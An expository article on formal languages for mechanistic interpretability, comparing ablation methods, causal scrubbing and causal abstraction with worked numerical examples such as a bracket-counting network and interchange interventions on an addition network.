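# Formal languages for mechanistic explanations of neural networks, and the limits of causal abstraction and causal scrubbing

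## Networks as computational graphs, and how claims about them are tested

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how the internal parts of a trained neural network produce its behaviour. Engineers write the training procedure, but the training sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network computes. Researchers therefore have to work out afterwards why, for example, a language model completes a sentence with one name and not another, much as they would study a compiled program whose source code is lost. A simple mechanistic explanation might be that one component counts the opening and closing brackets in a text and a later component uses the count to decide whether the brackets balance.

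Such a claim is easy to state in English but hard to test, so researchers have looked for formal languages that express explanations precisely enough for a mechanical procedure to check them. All of these languages start by treating the network as a computational graph.

### A network as a graph

A computational graph is a diagram of a calculation. Each node is one computation, and each arrow runs from one node to another that uses its output. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, the nodes might be attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the information at a single position. A node's value on a particular input is its activation, usually a long list of numbers. The arrows never form a loop within one run of the network, so a computer can compute the nodes in order from input to output.

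The nodes can also be finer or coarser than heads and MLPs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, defines a circuit as a subgraph of this loop-free graph whose nodes can be either components of the network or "features", patterns of activation that correspond to some human concept. Researchers in the field usually report the mechanisms they find as circuits.

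A graph with three nodes is enough to show the idea. Let X be the input, a single number, and let the other two nodes compute

A = max(0, X − 2)

Y = X + 3A

Arrows run from X to A, from X to Y, and from A to Y. On input 1, the activation of A is 0 and the output Y is 1. On input 4, A is 2 and Y is 10.

A causal model, a notion from statistics and philosophy, consists of variables and an equation for each variable that gives its value from its direct causes. The model is deterministic if the equations involve no randomness, and acyclic if no variable directly or indirectly causes itself. The two equations above, with X as the variable set from outside, are already a deterministic acyclic causal model. The nodes are variables, the arrows run from direct causes to their effects, and running the network is solving the equations in order. The same holds for a network of any size.

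Researchers can therefore use the central tool of causal reasoning, the intervention. To intervene on a node is to set it to a chosen value, regardless of its own equation, and let everything downstream run as usual. If the input X is 1 and someone sets A to 2, Y becomes 1 + 6 = 7. This intervention is informative because no ordinary run of the graph combines X = 1 with A = 2. In ordinary runs A is 2 only when X is 4, so someone who only observes them sees A = 2 alongside Y = 10 and cannot tell how much of the 10 came through A and how much came directly from X. Setting A to 0 while X stays at 4 gives Y = 4, so the route through A accounts for 6.

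In a graph this small the answer is visible in the equations. The equations of a large network are just as available, and far too many for anyone to read, so the experiments have to do the work. Interpretability researchers call the general procedure activation patching. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, slightly simplified, the effect of a set of components S on an input x is

effect = M(f(x)) − M(f(x with S set to h))

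where f is the network, M is some measure of performance, such as the network's preference for the right answer over a wrong one, and h is the replacement value. Everything then hangs on the choice of h.

### Three ways to knock out a part

Most claims about mechanisms include a claim that something does not matter: these five heads do the job, and the rest of the network is irrelevant to it. The natural test is to knock out the supposedly irrelevant part and see whether the behaviour survives. An intervention of this kind is an ablation, and there are three common versions. Zero ablation sets the part's activation to 0. Mean ablation sets it to the part's average activation over a dataset. Resampling ablation sets it to the activation that the part has on some other input, drawn at random from the dataset. (In the literature on causal abstraction, which treats an explanation as a simpler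 causal model of the network, the same replacement goes by the name of interchange intervention.)

*Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, makes the fullest case for resampling. It introduced a method for turning an explanation into a set of permitted swaps of activations. The post argues that "this part doesn't matter" should mean that the network does not rely on any information the part's activation carries about the present input, though it may still rely on the activation lying in its usual range. If the claim meant that the rest of the network never uses the part's output, replacing that output with enormous numbers would change nothing. In real networks this wrecks the behaviour, so hardly anyone can mean that. Resampling tests the weaker claim directly, because it replaces the activation with a typical one from a different input.

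Redwood Research's appendix to *Causal scrubbing* gives three objections to zero and mean ablation. The first is that they push the network into states it never normally enters, for no principled reason. If a component's activations lie on a ring, their mean falls in the empty middle, where training has done nothing to make the network behave sensibly. The second is that the measured effect can then be in either direction. The appendix describes a network that predicts a quantity and has a module that is unimportant on the data in question, but whose mean activation happens to push the prediction up.

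It is easy to put numbers to that. Let the network's output be b + 2(1 − a²), where b comes from the rest of the network and a is the activation of the module. On every input in the dataset a is either +1 or −1, each equally often. Then a² is always 1, the second term is always 0, and the module makes no difference to anything. The average of a is 0, so zero ablation and mean ablation coincide here, and both add 2 to the output. Measure the loss as the squared error, and look separately at inputs where the untouched network comes out 2 too high and inputs where it comes out 2 too low:

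| | Loss where the output is 2 too high | Loss where the output is 2 too low |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched network | 4 | 4 |
| Zero or mean ablation | 16 | 0 |
| Resampling ablation | 4 | 4 |

Mean ablation makes an idle module look valuable on the first group of inputs and harmful on the second. Resampling correctly shows no effect on either group, because swapping +1 for −1 does not change the output.

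The remaining complaint concerns variation, and here the error runs in the opposite direction, making a part that matters look idle. The appendix describes a hypothetical network with modules M1, M2 and M3, trained with dropout, which switches off random parts during training so that the network learns to work without them. The network normally computes its output from M1 and M2, but when M2 is off, it uses M3 instead and performs nearly as well. Zero ablation of M2 has the same effect as dropout, so M3 takes over and the experimenter concludes that M2 was doing nothing. Under resampling, M2 stays on and supplies information about the wrong input, and performance drops a good deal. The example is somewhat unrealistic, as the appendix notes, but it shows that the ablations test different things, since zero ablation is a fair test of whether the network could manage without M2 but a poor test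 of whether the unaltered network uses it.

Resampling can also put the network in off-distribution states. Each replacement activation is normal on its own, but it may be combined with activations that never normally occur with it, like A = 2 with X = 1 in the three-node graph. The result also depends on the dataset that supplies the replacements. If all its inputs share some property, swapping activations between them cannot show whether the network uses that property. Matching the test to the claim is therefore a stronger reason to resample than keeping the network on distribution.

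### Same answers, different workings

Ablations test claims about what happens inside a network. Comparing outputs is not enough for this, because an explanation can match the network's output on every input and still be wrong about how the network computes it.

Mergesort and quicksort are standard procedures that sort a list by different steps. Given the list 3, 1, 2, 4, mergesort cuts it into halves, sorts each half to get 1, 3 and 2, 4, and then merges the sorted halves. Quicksort picks one element as a pivot, such as 3, puts the smaller elements 1, 2 on one side and the larger element 4 on the other, and then sorts each side. Both return 1, 2, 3, 4, and their outputs also match on every other list of numbers.

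Logicians and computer scientists call two such functions extensionally equal, because they give the same output on every input in the stated domain, but intensionally different, because they compute that output in different ways. *The Agda Universal Algebra Library, Part 1* (2021) draws the distinction with such a pair of sorting functions and remarks that few people would call them the same. Extensional equality depends on the domain chosen. Redwood Research, for instance, requires only that a rewritten version of a network agree with the original on the dataset under study, so the two may give different outputs on other inputs.

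An intensional difference shows up under intervention. Halfway through, mergesort holds the sorted first half, 1, 3. If we replace that with 5, 6 from a run on another list, the final output becomes 2, 4, 5, 6. Quicksort never holds the sorted first half of the original list, so it has no step at which to make that replacement. Someone who described a quicksort program as a mergesort would predict every output correctly but mispredict the effects of interventions. This is why mechanistic claims need tests of their own. Barez and colleagues raise the same worry about the common practice of training a more readable network to imitate part of the original and then studying the imitation. The two can produce the same output by different internal algorithms, so a circuit found in the copy may not exist in the original.

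Extensional equality at least has a clean definition, which is that two programs compute the same function. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* notes that no general procedure can decide whether this holds. If the set of inputs is finite and small enough, one can check by trying them all.

Intensional sameness, which means being the same algorithm, has no agreed definition. *Theoretical Computer Science for the Working Category Theorist* (2017) places algorithms between the programs that implement them and the functions they compute. Alice's mergesort and Bob's mergesort are then two programs but one algorithm, and both compute the same function as quicksort. It is hard to decide which programs count as "essentially the same". The possible answers range from treating every program as its own algorithm to treating all programs that compute the same function as one algorithm, which would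 make mergesort and quicksort the same. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008) collects intermediate cases on which competent people could disagree, such as two procedures that do identical calculations but format the result differently, or quicksort applied to two different orderings of the numbers. The paper suggests that there is probably no single notion of sameness to capture. If that is right for short textbook programs, anyone who requires an explanation to name "the algorithm" inside a neural network also needs to say which differences count.

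### What an explanation is, and what makes it correct

The rest of the subject depends on what counts as a mechanistic explanation and what makes one correct. An explanation might be a list of important components, a labelled diagram, or a complete program with a statement of which part of the network carries out each step. The form chosen limits what correctness can mean. For example, a list of components doesn't specify what each one computes, so no experiment can show that the list is wrong about those computations.

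In 2022 researchers mostly settled both questions case by case. Redwood Research called the evaluation methods of the time ad hoc and gave examples. Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum had studied a small network trained on modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock face) and claimed that it used a few specific frequencies. Zero-ablating those frequencies raised the loss sharply, while zero-ablating random other frequencies had no effect. Another team studied how GPT-2, an early language model, picks the right name in sentences about one person giving something to another. They mean-ablated everything outside their proposed circuit to test whether the circuit could do the task alone. Anthropic researchers offered six separate lines of evidence in their work on induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

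Each of these checks is reasonable for its own claim, but they use different replacement values and measures, so their results have no common scale. A reader must understand both the explanation and the behaviour in depth, then use their own judgement to assess the result. The checks on modular addition and on GPT-2 also mainly test which parts of the network produce the behaviour. Researchers now call a circuit necessary if knocking it out damages the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything else is replaced. A circuit could pass both tests even if the account of what its parts compute is false, just as someone could correctly locate the sorting routine in a program and still be wrong about what it does.

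Redwood Research wanted something closer to property-based testing, in which a programmer states what should be true of a program and a machine searches for violations. Causal abstraction has a similar aim. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's goal as finding intelligible algorithms that faithfully simplify the low-level details of a network.

These proposals have not given the field a common standard. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of causal approaches, still found that most studies used ad hoc evaluations and shared no theoretical foundations. In a survey two years later, Barez and colleagues list causal scrubbing and interchange interventions as popular ways to check a circuit, but call the lack of standardised evaluation a persistent challenge. For the same behaviour, one team may report a circuit of attention heads, another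 a circuit of learned features and a third a circuit of single neurons, each with a measure of success that does not apply to the others. Many papers report hand-picked examples and leave out simple baselines. Barez and colleagues propose a framework of five dimensions for evaluation, but grant that their metrics are not the only correct ones and that the thresholds for success may lack a theoretical basis.

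Careful study of a single case does not guarantee a complete explanation either. A survey by Barez and colleagues describes successive attempts to explain small networks trained on group operations, a family of algebraic tasks that includes modular addition. These networks are about as simple as trained networks get. One team published an explanation of the learned algorithm in 2023. A second team argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and offered a different one. In 2025 a third team found both incomplete and gave a broader account that incorporated them. The survey leaves open whether mechanistic explanations have an objective ground truth.

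## What a formal language for explanations has to express

A formal language for explanations has to specify three things that English leaves vague. Its syntax defines which statements can be written, its semantics defines what each statement claims about the network, and its check is the procedure for testing that claim.

### Syntax, semantics and check

Suppose a network takes a string of brackets and outputs whether it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Someone proposes that component A holds the difference between the two counts and that component B outputs "equal" when the difference is zero. This explanation could be written as a graph with two labelled nodes and an arrow between them, plus a statement of which part of the network each node represents, but that would specify only its syntax.

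The semantics has to specify what a graph means, because the same graph could be read in several ways. "A holds the difference" might mean only that an observer could work out the difference from A's activation, that B uses this information, or that B uses this information and nothing else from A. If A's activation carried the difference but B did not use it, the explanation would be true on the first reading and false on the other two.

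A check can also be weaker than the claim it tests. Suppose an experimenter runs the network on "()", replaces A's activation with the one it has on "(((", and sees the output change from "equal" to "unequal". The explanation predicts this, but so does a rival in which A holds only a yes or no, according to whether the counts match, and B passes it on. Swapping A's activation and reading the output can't distinguish the two explanations, because in both of them the output depends only on whether the counts match in the string that supplied the new activation. If A holds the difference, though, its activation must differ between "(" and "(((", whereas a yes-or-no component could have the same activation on both.

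### Eight requirements

There is no agreed list of requirements for a formal language for explanations. Even within causal abstraction, Zennaro (2022) observes in *Abstraction between structural causal models* that the maps that count as abstractions vary considerably between proposals. The eight requirements below come from different parts of the literature. The example claims are all about the imaginary bracket network.

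| What the language must express | A claim that needs it |
|---|---|
| Which parts matter | A and B do all the work, and the other components are irrelevant. |
| What each part represents | A's activation stands for the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones. |
| The inputs covered | The explanation holds for strings of up to 40 brackets. |
| Approximate and continuous features | A's activation grows in proportion to the difference, to within 5%. |
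| Unstructured noise | The other components add small, patternless errors that almost never change the answer. |
| How specific the claim is | A holds the exact difference, which is more than its sign. |
| How explanations combine | The network also reports how deeply the brackets nest, and it uses A for both tasks. |
| Use by a program | On this string the network reached its answer by an unusual route. |

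A circuit is enough to express which parts matter, since it leaves the others out. Redwood Research asks for a correspondence that also specifies which intermediate calculation each part carries out. The explanation may still cover only some of what happens. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes the high-level model in causal abstraction as a "probably partial" characterisation of how the task works.

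Saying what a part represents takes more than a label. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adopts three criteria from Jacqueline Harding. An activation represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the network uses that information in its task, and if the activation can misrepresent the property. Misrepresentation means that patching in the activation from another input can predictably make the network treat an input that lacks the property as one that has it. For the bracket network, patching A from "(((" should make the network treat "()" as a string with three extra opening brackets. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses causal abstraction to say when a system implements a computation over such representations.

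A claim about representation also needs a stated range of inputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which human annotators tried to work out what certain directions (fixed combinations of neurons) stood for in the activations of BERT, an early language model. The annotators reached very different answers depending on which dataset supplied the examples.

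Many features also come in degrees. Sharkey and colleagues discuss a widely held hypothesis that networks represent a concept as a direction and its intensity as the distance along that direction. A language with only on/off variables can't express that intensity. A formal language should also let an explanation approximate the output. *Research agenda: Formalizing abstractions of computations*, a proposal for a general theory of simplified descriptions, gives the example of someone who cares only about the five most significant digits of a result.

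Noise is harder to handle. Gross, in *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, calls "unstructured noise" the remaining bottleneck for his programme of turning explanations into proofs. In practice, researchers seldom know whether what they have left unexplained is noise. Sparse autoencoders, for example, are small auxiliary networks that approximate an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Some researchers put the difference into an "error node", which holds everything the features don't capture. Sharkey and colleagues report that inserting a dictionary of 16 million features into GPT-4 reduced its language modelling to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. They also report that much of the error is predictable from the original activation, so it isn't purely random. A language should therefore let people write "the rest is noise"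 and "the rest is unexplained" as different claims, since only the first can be refuted by finding a pattern.

How specific a claim should be depends on its purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry's Koan, a maxim that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision. They add that one must also choose a metric to define precision. For example, allowing a 5% error in A's activation is different from allowing errors on 5% of strings.

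Less research has addressed how explanations combine. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) complain that researchers mostly study circuits one at a time and rarely examine how they relate or compose, although networks reuse parts such as induction heads for many tasks. A language that lets people combine explanations must also specify whether two explanations that each pass a test still pass when combined.

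Finally, the user of an explanation might be a program. *Research agenda* leaves open whether useful abstractions must be understandable to people. One intended application is mechanistic anomaly detection, in which a program flags an input if the network handles it by a different mechanism from the one it used before. The program has to compare mechanisms, which doesn't require anyone to understand them. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a similar use, in which mathematical explanations replace natural-language ones in an attempt to verify that a network won't behave dangerously.

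### Which statements count as mechanistic explanations

Some true and useful statements about a network aren't mechanistic explanations of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose four conditions, and a statement must meet all four to be a valid mechanistic explanation.

- **Model-level.** The explanation concerns the neural network itself. A chatbot is a larger system, with a method for picking words from the network's probabilities and perhaps tools or several models. Explaining its behaviour from its written reasoning is a system-level explanation.
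- **Ontic.** The explanation refers to real entities inside the network. A convenient fiction that helps people predict the output doesn't qualify.
- **Causal-mechanistic.** The explanation traces a continuous chain of steps from cause to effect. This excludes correlations ("long strings usually get the answer 'unequal'"), statements of purpose ("A is there to help with brackets") and appeals to general laws in place of a causal chain.
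- **Falsifiable.** The explanation yields predictions that a test could contradict.

These four conditions restrict the content of an explanation but not its form, so a paragraph of English could meet them. They are also stricter than the field's usage. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* classifies sparse autoencoders as correlational and notes that mechanistic interpretability does not enforce a causal definition of mechanism.

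Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. Behavioural faithfulness requires only that the explanation and the network give the same outputs. Explanatory faithfulness requires that, for inputs from a stated distribution, the intermediate activations given by the explanation closely match the network's at each layer. This would distinguish mergesort from quicksort. But an explanation such as "A holds the difference" gives the number 3, while the network has a long list of activations, and the definition includes neither a way to translate between them nor a measure of closeness. It also assumes that every trained network has an "ur-explanation", an idealised account in terms of its own learned structures, for faithful explanations to approximate. Barez and colleagues leave open whether this is so.

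### Virtues of an explanation

Two valid explanations can still differ in quality. *Evaluating Explanations* collects criteria for choosing between them from four traditions in the philosophy of science and gives most of them a formula. The Bayesian criteria are the easiest to work through by hand. Suppose two components are each active on half of all inputs, and on the one input observed so far both are active. One explanation is that the first component drives the second, so they always agree. The other is that they are independent. With logarithms to base 2:

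| Virtue | Definition | Always agree | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Probability of the data, given the explanation | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Descriptiveness | Sum of the log probabilities of the separate observations | −2 | −2 |
| Co-explanation | Log of accuracy, minus descriptiveness | 1 | 0 |
| Precision | Log probability of the data to expect if the explanation is true | −1 | −2 |
| Power | Descriptiveness to expect if the explanation is true | −2 | −2 |
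| Unification | Precision minus power | 1 | 0 |

The two explanations account equally well for each component alone. The first does better because it connects the two observations, and co-explanation measures that gain in bits. Unification measures the same gain before any data arrive. The remaining Bayesian term is the prior, the explanation's probability given background theory.

Consistency, simplicity and fruitfulness come from Thomas Kuhn. Fruitfulness is the probability that an explanation gives to data that was unavailable when it was devised. The idea that a good explanation is hard to vary comes from the physicist David Deutsch. Ayonrinde and Jaburi formalise this as a local maximum of log accuracy minus complexity, where every small edit lowers the score. For example, a patch that improves the fit by 3 bits but adds 5 bits of complexity lowers the score by 2 bits. The last criterion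 is "nomologicity", an appeal to general laws about neural networks.

Simplicity causes the most trouble because it has at least three measures: the number of entities, the length of the description, and the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation. These measures can rank the same explanations differently. In earlier work, Ayonrinde and co-authors judged sparse autoencoders by description length, whereas others had counted active features. *Evaluating Explanations* says this change led to a principled choice of dictionary size and a unique explanation in terms of features, but it still calls the right measure of simplicity an open question.

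Ayonrinde and Jaburi then rate four methods. They find circuit explanations in the style of causal abstraction strong on accuracy and falsifiability, but weak on unification, co-explanation and general laws. Features from sparse autoencoders may be too easy to vary, since some have little effect on the network's later behaviour and so act as free parameters. They give the highest ratings to compact proofs, which convert an explanation into a proved bound on the network's performance. Jaburi is on the team that develops compact proofs (Gibson, Gross and colleagues, 2024, *Compact Proofs*). The ratings have only three grades and come from a rubric rather than being calculated from the formulas. Calculating them would require each explanation to assign probabilities to data, which an ordinary circuit diagram does not do.

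### Where the requirements conflict

A strict definition of a correct explanation can reject useful approximations and still accept useless explanations. *Research agenda* starts from an exact condition on a computation that moves from one state to the next and a map that simplifies each state. Simplifying a state and then taking a simplified step must give the same result as taking the real step and then simplifying.

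Suppose the state is a number, each step doubles it, and the simplification rounds it to the nearest whole number. The states 1.0 and 1.4 both round to 1. After a step they become 2.0 and 2.8, which round to 2 and 3. No rule based only on the rounded state can give both answers, so the exact condition rejects "the program doubles a whole number", although most people would find that a fair description. It accepts two useless descriptions: the full, unsimplified computation and a description with a single state that never changes. The agenda proposes to exclude these by also requiring that an abstraction be minimal and that it predict the aspects of the output someone cares about. It acknowledges that much of the difficulty comes from how vague those two goals are.

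A language that tolerates small errors needs rules for how they accumulate, because a limit on the error at each step doesn't limit the error at the end. One doubling turns the gap of 0.4 into 0.8. After ten doublings, the true value is 1,433.6 and the description predicts 1,024.

In the discussion below *Research agenda*, one commenter argued that abstractions are almost always leaky, so the leaks should be central to the theory, and gave a 20% chance that a safety result restricted to exact abstractions would be useful. The agenda's author agreed that practically every abstraction of a neural network would leak, but expected most of the exact theory to carry over. The rounding example supports the commenter's view, because the accumulation of error is a problem that doesn't arise in the exact theory.

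Completeness and minimality can also conflict. Suppose a network works as long as either its main component or its backup works. A circuit with only the main component reproduces the network's behaviour but is incomplete, because removing that component breaks the circuit but not the network. Adding the backup makes the circuit complete, but the backup then looks superfluous, because removing it alone changes nothing. The formal criterion for minimality addresses this by allowing other components to be removed first, since the backup matters once the main component is gone. Applying the criterion requires a search through subsets of the circuit's components, and a circuit of 30 components has over a billion subsets. Even with this criterion, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi note, it is not always possible to satisfy faithfulness, completeness and minimality together.

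One of their conditions, that the causal chain have no unexplained gaps, conflicts with another item on the list. It rules out the partial explanations that researchers actually produce, unless the language can mark the gaps.

Human readers and programs may also need different things from an explanation. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* concedes that an explanation people find valid might not be valid in the formal sense that ARC's approach requires, and that this is hard to judge without a better formalisation. Conversely, a network may use some concepts that have no human translation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call these alien concepts and conjecture, without argument, that few of them matter. Choosing a formalism early is also risky. A commenter on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* objected that ARC had committed itself to one form of explanation, built on independence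 assumptions from statistics, without much evidence that good explanations take that form.

### What the lists of open problems ask for

Lawrence Chan, one of the creators of causal scrubbing, makes the most direct request for a formal language. In *What I would do if I wasn't at ARC Evals* (2023), he lists "defining a language for explanations and interpretations" first among his ideas for ambitious interpretability research. He considers both causal abstraction and causal scrubbing unsatisfactory "for several reasons", but he wrote the post quickly and doesn't list them. He does criticise the usual measures of an explanation's quality, because most of them test only extensional equality. He asks whether any such measure is enough to recover good explanations and, if not, whether someone can construct examples where it fails. He also wants explanations that account for much more of a network's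 behaviour. By his figures, the published explanation of how GPT-2 picks the right name recovers only about 50% of the loss under causal scrubbing, where 100% would mean that the scrubbed network did as well as the original.

Sharkey and colleagues, whose review pools the views of about thirty researchers, want firmer formal foundations. They say that the formalisms of causality have not yet produced canonical mediators, meaning a standard answer to which parts of a network an explanation should be about. A language could have a flawless semantics and still be of little use if nobody knew what its variables should stand for. The feature, the field's most common unit, has no satisfactory formal definition. Most methods also describe activations and pay little attention to how the weights compute them.

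The same review divides the work of reverse engineering into decomposing a network, describing what the components do, and validating the descriptions. It treats every description as a hypothesis until someone has tested it, and says that researchers have commonly mistaken hypotheses for conclusions. The tests it recommends vary in how much they demand:

- predicting a component's activations on new inputs, or the effects of ablating it
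- explaining unusual failures, or using the explanation to construct an input that fools the network
- replacing part of the network with a handmade part built from the explanation, as one team did with the curve detectors of an image model
- trying the interpretability method on a network whose workings are known because people wrote its weights
- using the explanation for a practical task, and doing better than methods that don't need it

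Passing one of these tests doesn't guarantee passing another. A description might correctly predict when a component is active but be wrong about what the rest of the network does with it. Replacing the component with a handmade one is a more demanding test, because the rest of the network has to be able to use the new part's outputs, but it still can't distinguish two designs that give the same outputs.

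Sharkey and colleagues also suggest checking a description against one produced by a second method and rejecting the hypothesis if the two differ. This works only if one can tell a contradiction from a difference in detail. For example, "A counts brackets" and "A adds 1 for each opening bracket and subtracts 1 for each closing one" differ, but could both be true of the same component. Deciding whether two descriptions conflict requires knowing what each implies about the network, so even this informal check depends on a semantics.

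## Causal abstraction, which states an explanation as a simpler causal model

In causal abstraction, an explanation is itself a causal model, much smaller than the network and with nodes that people can read. The network is the low-level graph, L, and the explanation is the high-level graph, H. Whoever proposes H also supplies a correspondence, which matches each node of H to a part of L. The theory then needs a criterion for when H is a faithful simplification of L. Researchers first studied this question for systems such as elections and the weather, and an early criterion turned out to be too permissive.

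### From exact transformations to constructive abstraction

In 2017 Rubenstein and colleagues defined an exact transformation between two causal models, L and H, using two maps. The map τ translates each state of L (a full set of values for its nodes) into a state of H, and ω translates interventions on L into interventions on H. The models may involve chance, so for every intervention on L that the modeller allows, intervening and then translating the results with τ must give the same probabilities as making the translated intervention on H.

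*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2019) illustrates this with an election. L contains 99 voters, two advertisements that a campaign may run, and the total vote. H replaces the voters with three groups of 33 and records only each group's vote and who won. H is an exact transformation of L if the members of each group all respond to the advertisements in the same way and the only interventions are on the advertisements. Changing one voter's mind has no clear counterpart in H.

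They object that the definition treats far too many differences as inessential. Any two unrelated models, say of a thermostat and an election, count as abstractions of each other if the outside conditions are fixed so that each model has only one possible outcome, and no interventions are allowed. The condition holds when τ sends every state of the thermostat model to the election model's one outcome, and it also holds for the same kind of map in the other direction.

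Requiring a match for every distribution over the outside conditions removes that case but leaves others. Suppose a switch controls a lamp in one model, so the lamp always copies the switch, while the two are independent in a second model. The first model allows only interventions on the switch, and the second allows only interventions that set the switch and the lamp to the same value. After any allowed intervention, the switch and lamp match in both models, so each model is again a transformation of the other, although the switch affects the lamp only in the first. This happens because ω is chosen separately from τ. Here τ leaves every state unchanged, while ω turns "set the switch" into "set the switch and the lamp".

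In a third example H has more detail than L. It contains an extra on/off node that τ always sets to "on", and when the node is off, H may behave in any way at all. Beckers and Halpern respond to such cases with a series of stricter notions, each of which adds to the one before:

| Notion | Added requirement | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform transformation | The match holds for every distribution over the outside conditions | Unrelated models that match in one fixed situation |
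| τ-abstraction | τ alone determines which interventions correspond, and every state of H is the translation of some state of L | The switch and lamp; models with more detail than L |
| Strong τ-abstraction | Every intervention on H has a counterpart in L | Nodes of H that nobody can set separately |
| Constructive abstraction | Each node of H has its own group of nodes in L, and the groups don't overlap | Nodes of H that share parts of L |

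A picture of 100 by 100 black and white pixels illustrates what the third step adds. H has two nodes, the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. The halves share a quarter of the picture, so the two counts cannot differ by more than 2,500. No change to the pixels sets one count and leaves the other free, so H is a τ-abstraction but not a strong one.

Beckers and Halpern expected constructive abstraction to be the most useful notion in practice, and conjectured that strong abstractions are constructive apart from minor technical exceptions. They kept the weaker notions because some sensible simplifications need them. For example, one can describe a falling object by its kinetic and potential energy instead of its speed, height and mass, as long as nobody intervenes on the mass alone.

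### The definition, and a case that fails it

Interpretability researchers adopted constructive abstraction. A neural network is deterministic once its input is fixed, so the definition no longer needs probabilities. The correspondence assigns a group of nodes in L to each node of H, and the alignment map τ translates the activations of the group into a value of that node. H ignores any node of L that belongs to no group. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give the condition that H must satisfy, which in slightly simpler notation is

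τ(L(x, i)) = H(τ(x), τ(i))

Here x is an input, i is an intervention on one or more whole groups, and L(x, i) is the list of values of all the nodes of L when the network runs on x with i in place. The right-hand side is defined the same way for H. The equation means that intervening in the network and then translating the result gives the same values as translating the intervention and then carrying it out in the explanation. It must hold for every input and every such intervention, including the empty one, so H must also predict what the network does without any intervention.

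In their 2025 paper on the theory of causal abstraction, Geiger and colleagues prove that every correspondence of this kind breaks down into three operations: dropping nodes of L, merging nodes into groups, and merging values that H doesn't distinguish. Their illustration is a small network that finds the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂:

A = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

B = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

C = x₁ + x₂

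output = (A + B + C) / 2

On input (7, 2), A is 5, B is 0 and C is 9, so the output is 7. The paper drops C, merges A and B into one node, and then merges the values of that node until it records only which number is larger. The resulting H computes which number is larger and outputs that number, which is correct on every input.

The paper presents this H as an abstraction of the network, but H fails the equation. If we run the network on (1, 2) but set A and B to the values they have on (7, 2), which are 5 and 0, the output is (5 + 0 + 3) / 2 = 4. In H, the same intervention sets the merged node to "the first number is larger", so H outputs the first number, 1. The outputs differ because A and B also encode the size of the gap between the numbers, which the network uses. H is therefore an abstraction only under interventions that change the inputs and leave the merged node alone.

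### Interchange interventions and their accuracy

Nobody can write τ down directly for a trained network, so an experimenter doesn't know which activations in L correspond to setting a node of H to 9. Interchange interventions avoid this problem by using inputs to produce matching values in both graphs. The experimenter runs L on a base input, but replaces one group's activations with those produced by a source input. The experimenter then does the same in H, with the corresponding node and the same two inputs, and compares the two outputs.

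Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these experiments in which the outputs agree. If the base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three numbers. Let H first compute S = x + y and then output S + z. Suppose that the network really computes T = y + z first and then adds x, and that someone wrongly matches S with the place where the network holds T. The two graphs give the same sum on every input, so only interventions can reveal the error:

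| Base | Source | Prediction of H | Output of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 9) | 9 + 3 = 12 | 1 + 14 = 15 |
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 6) | 9 + 3 = 12 | 1 + 11 = 12 |

The first test refutes H, but H passes the second by accident. If the source is (x′, y′, z′), H predicts x′ + y′ + z, while the network gives x + y′ + z′. These are equal exactly when x − z = x′ − z′, and in the second row both differences are −2. That row uses the pair of inputs from the 2021 paper, which were meant only to show how the method works. In a later explanation of the same idea, Stanford AI Lab used (1, 3, 5) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source. H would fail on that pair, since it predicts 14 and this network gives 12.

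A single agreement is therefore weak evidence. If each number is an integer from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million pairs of base and source. The wrong H agrees with the network on only 6.7% of these pairs, so its IIA is very low. But IIA depends on which inputs are in the dataset. If every input had equal first and last numbers, such as (3, 5, 3), then x − z would always be 0 and the wrong H would have an IIA of 100%.

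When an explanation passes on all pairs, the experimenter learns more than other common methods can show. A probe, for example, is a small model trained to read some property off a network's activations, and it can find information that the network never uses. If swapping the activations at one place always has the effect that H predicts for S, the network must be using what that place holds in the way H uses x + y. The activations there might still be correlated with z, but the network wouldn't be relying on them for z's value. The version of H in the 2021 paper has a second intermediate node, which copies z and needs its own tests before H as a whole counts as an abstraction.

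### Why matching outputs is weaker than the definition

The equation compares the values of all the nodes in H, whereas IIA compares only the outputs. In the imaginary bracket network from earlier, swapping A's activation couldn't show whether A holds the difference between the counts or only whether they match. Suppose A holds the difference according to H, but actually holds only whether the counts match. IIA is still 100%, but the strings "(" and "(((" produce the same activation, which τ would have to translate as 1 for the first string and 3 for the second. A function can't give two outputs for the same input, so H is not an abstraction of the network.

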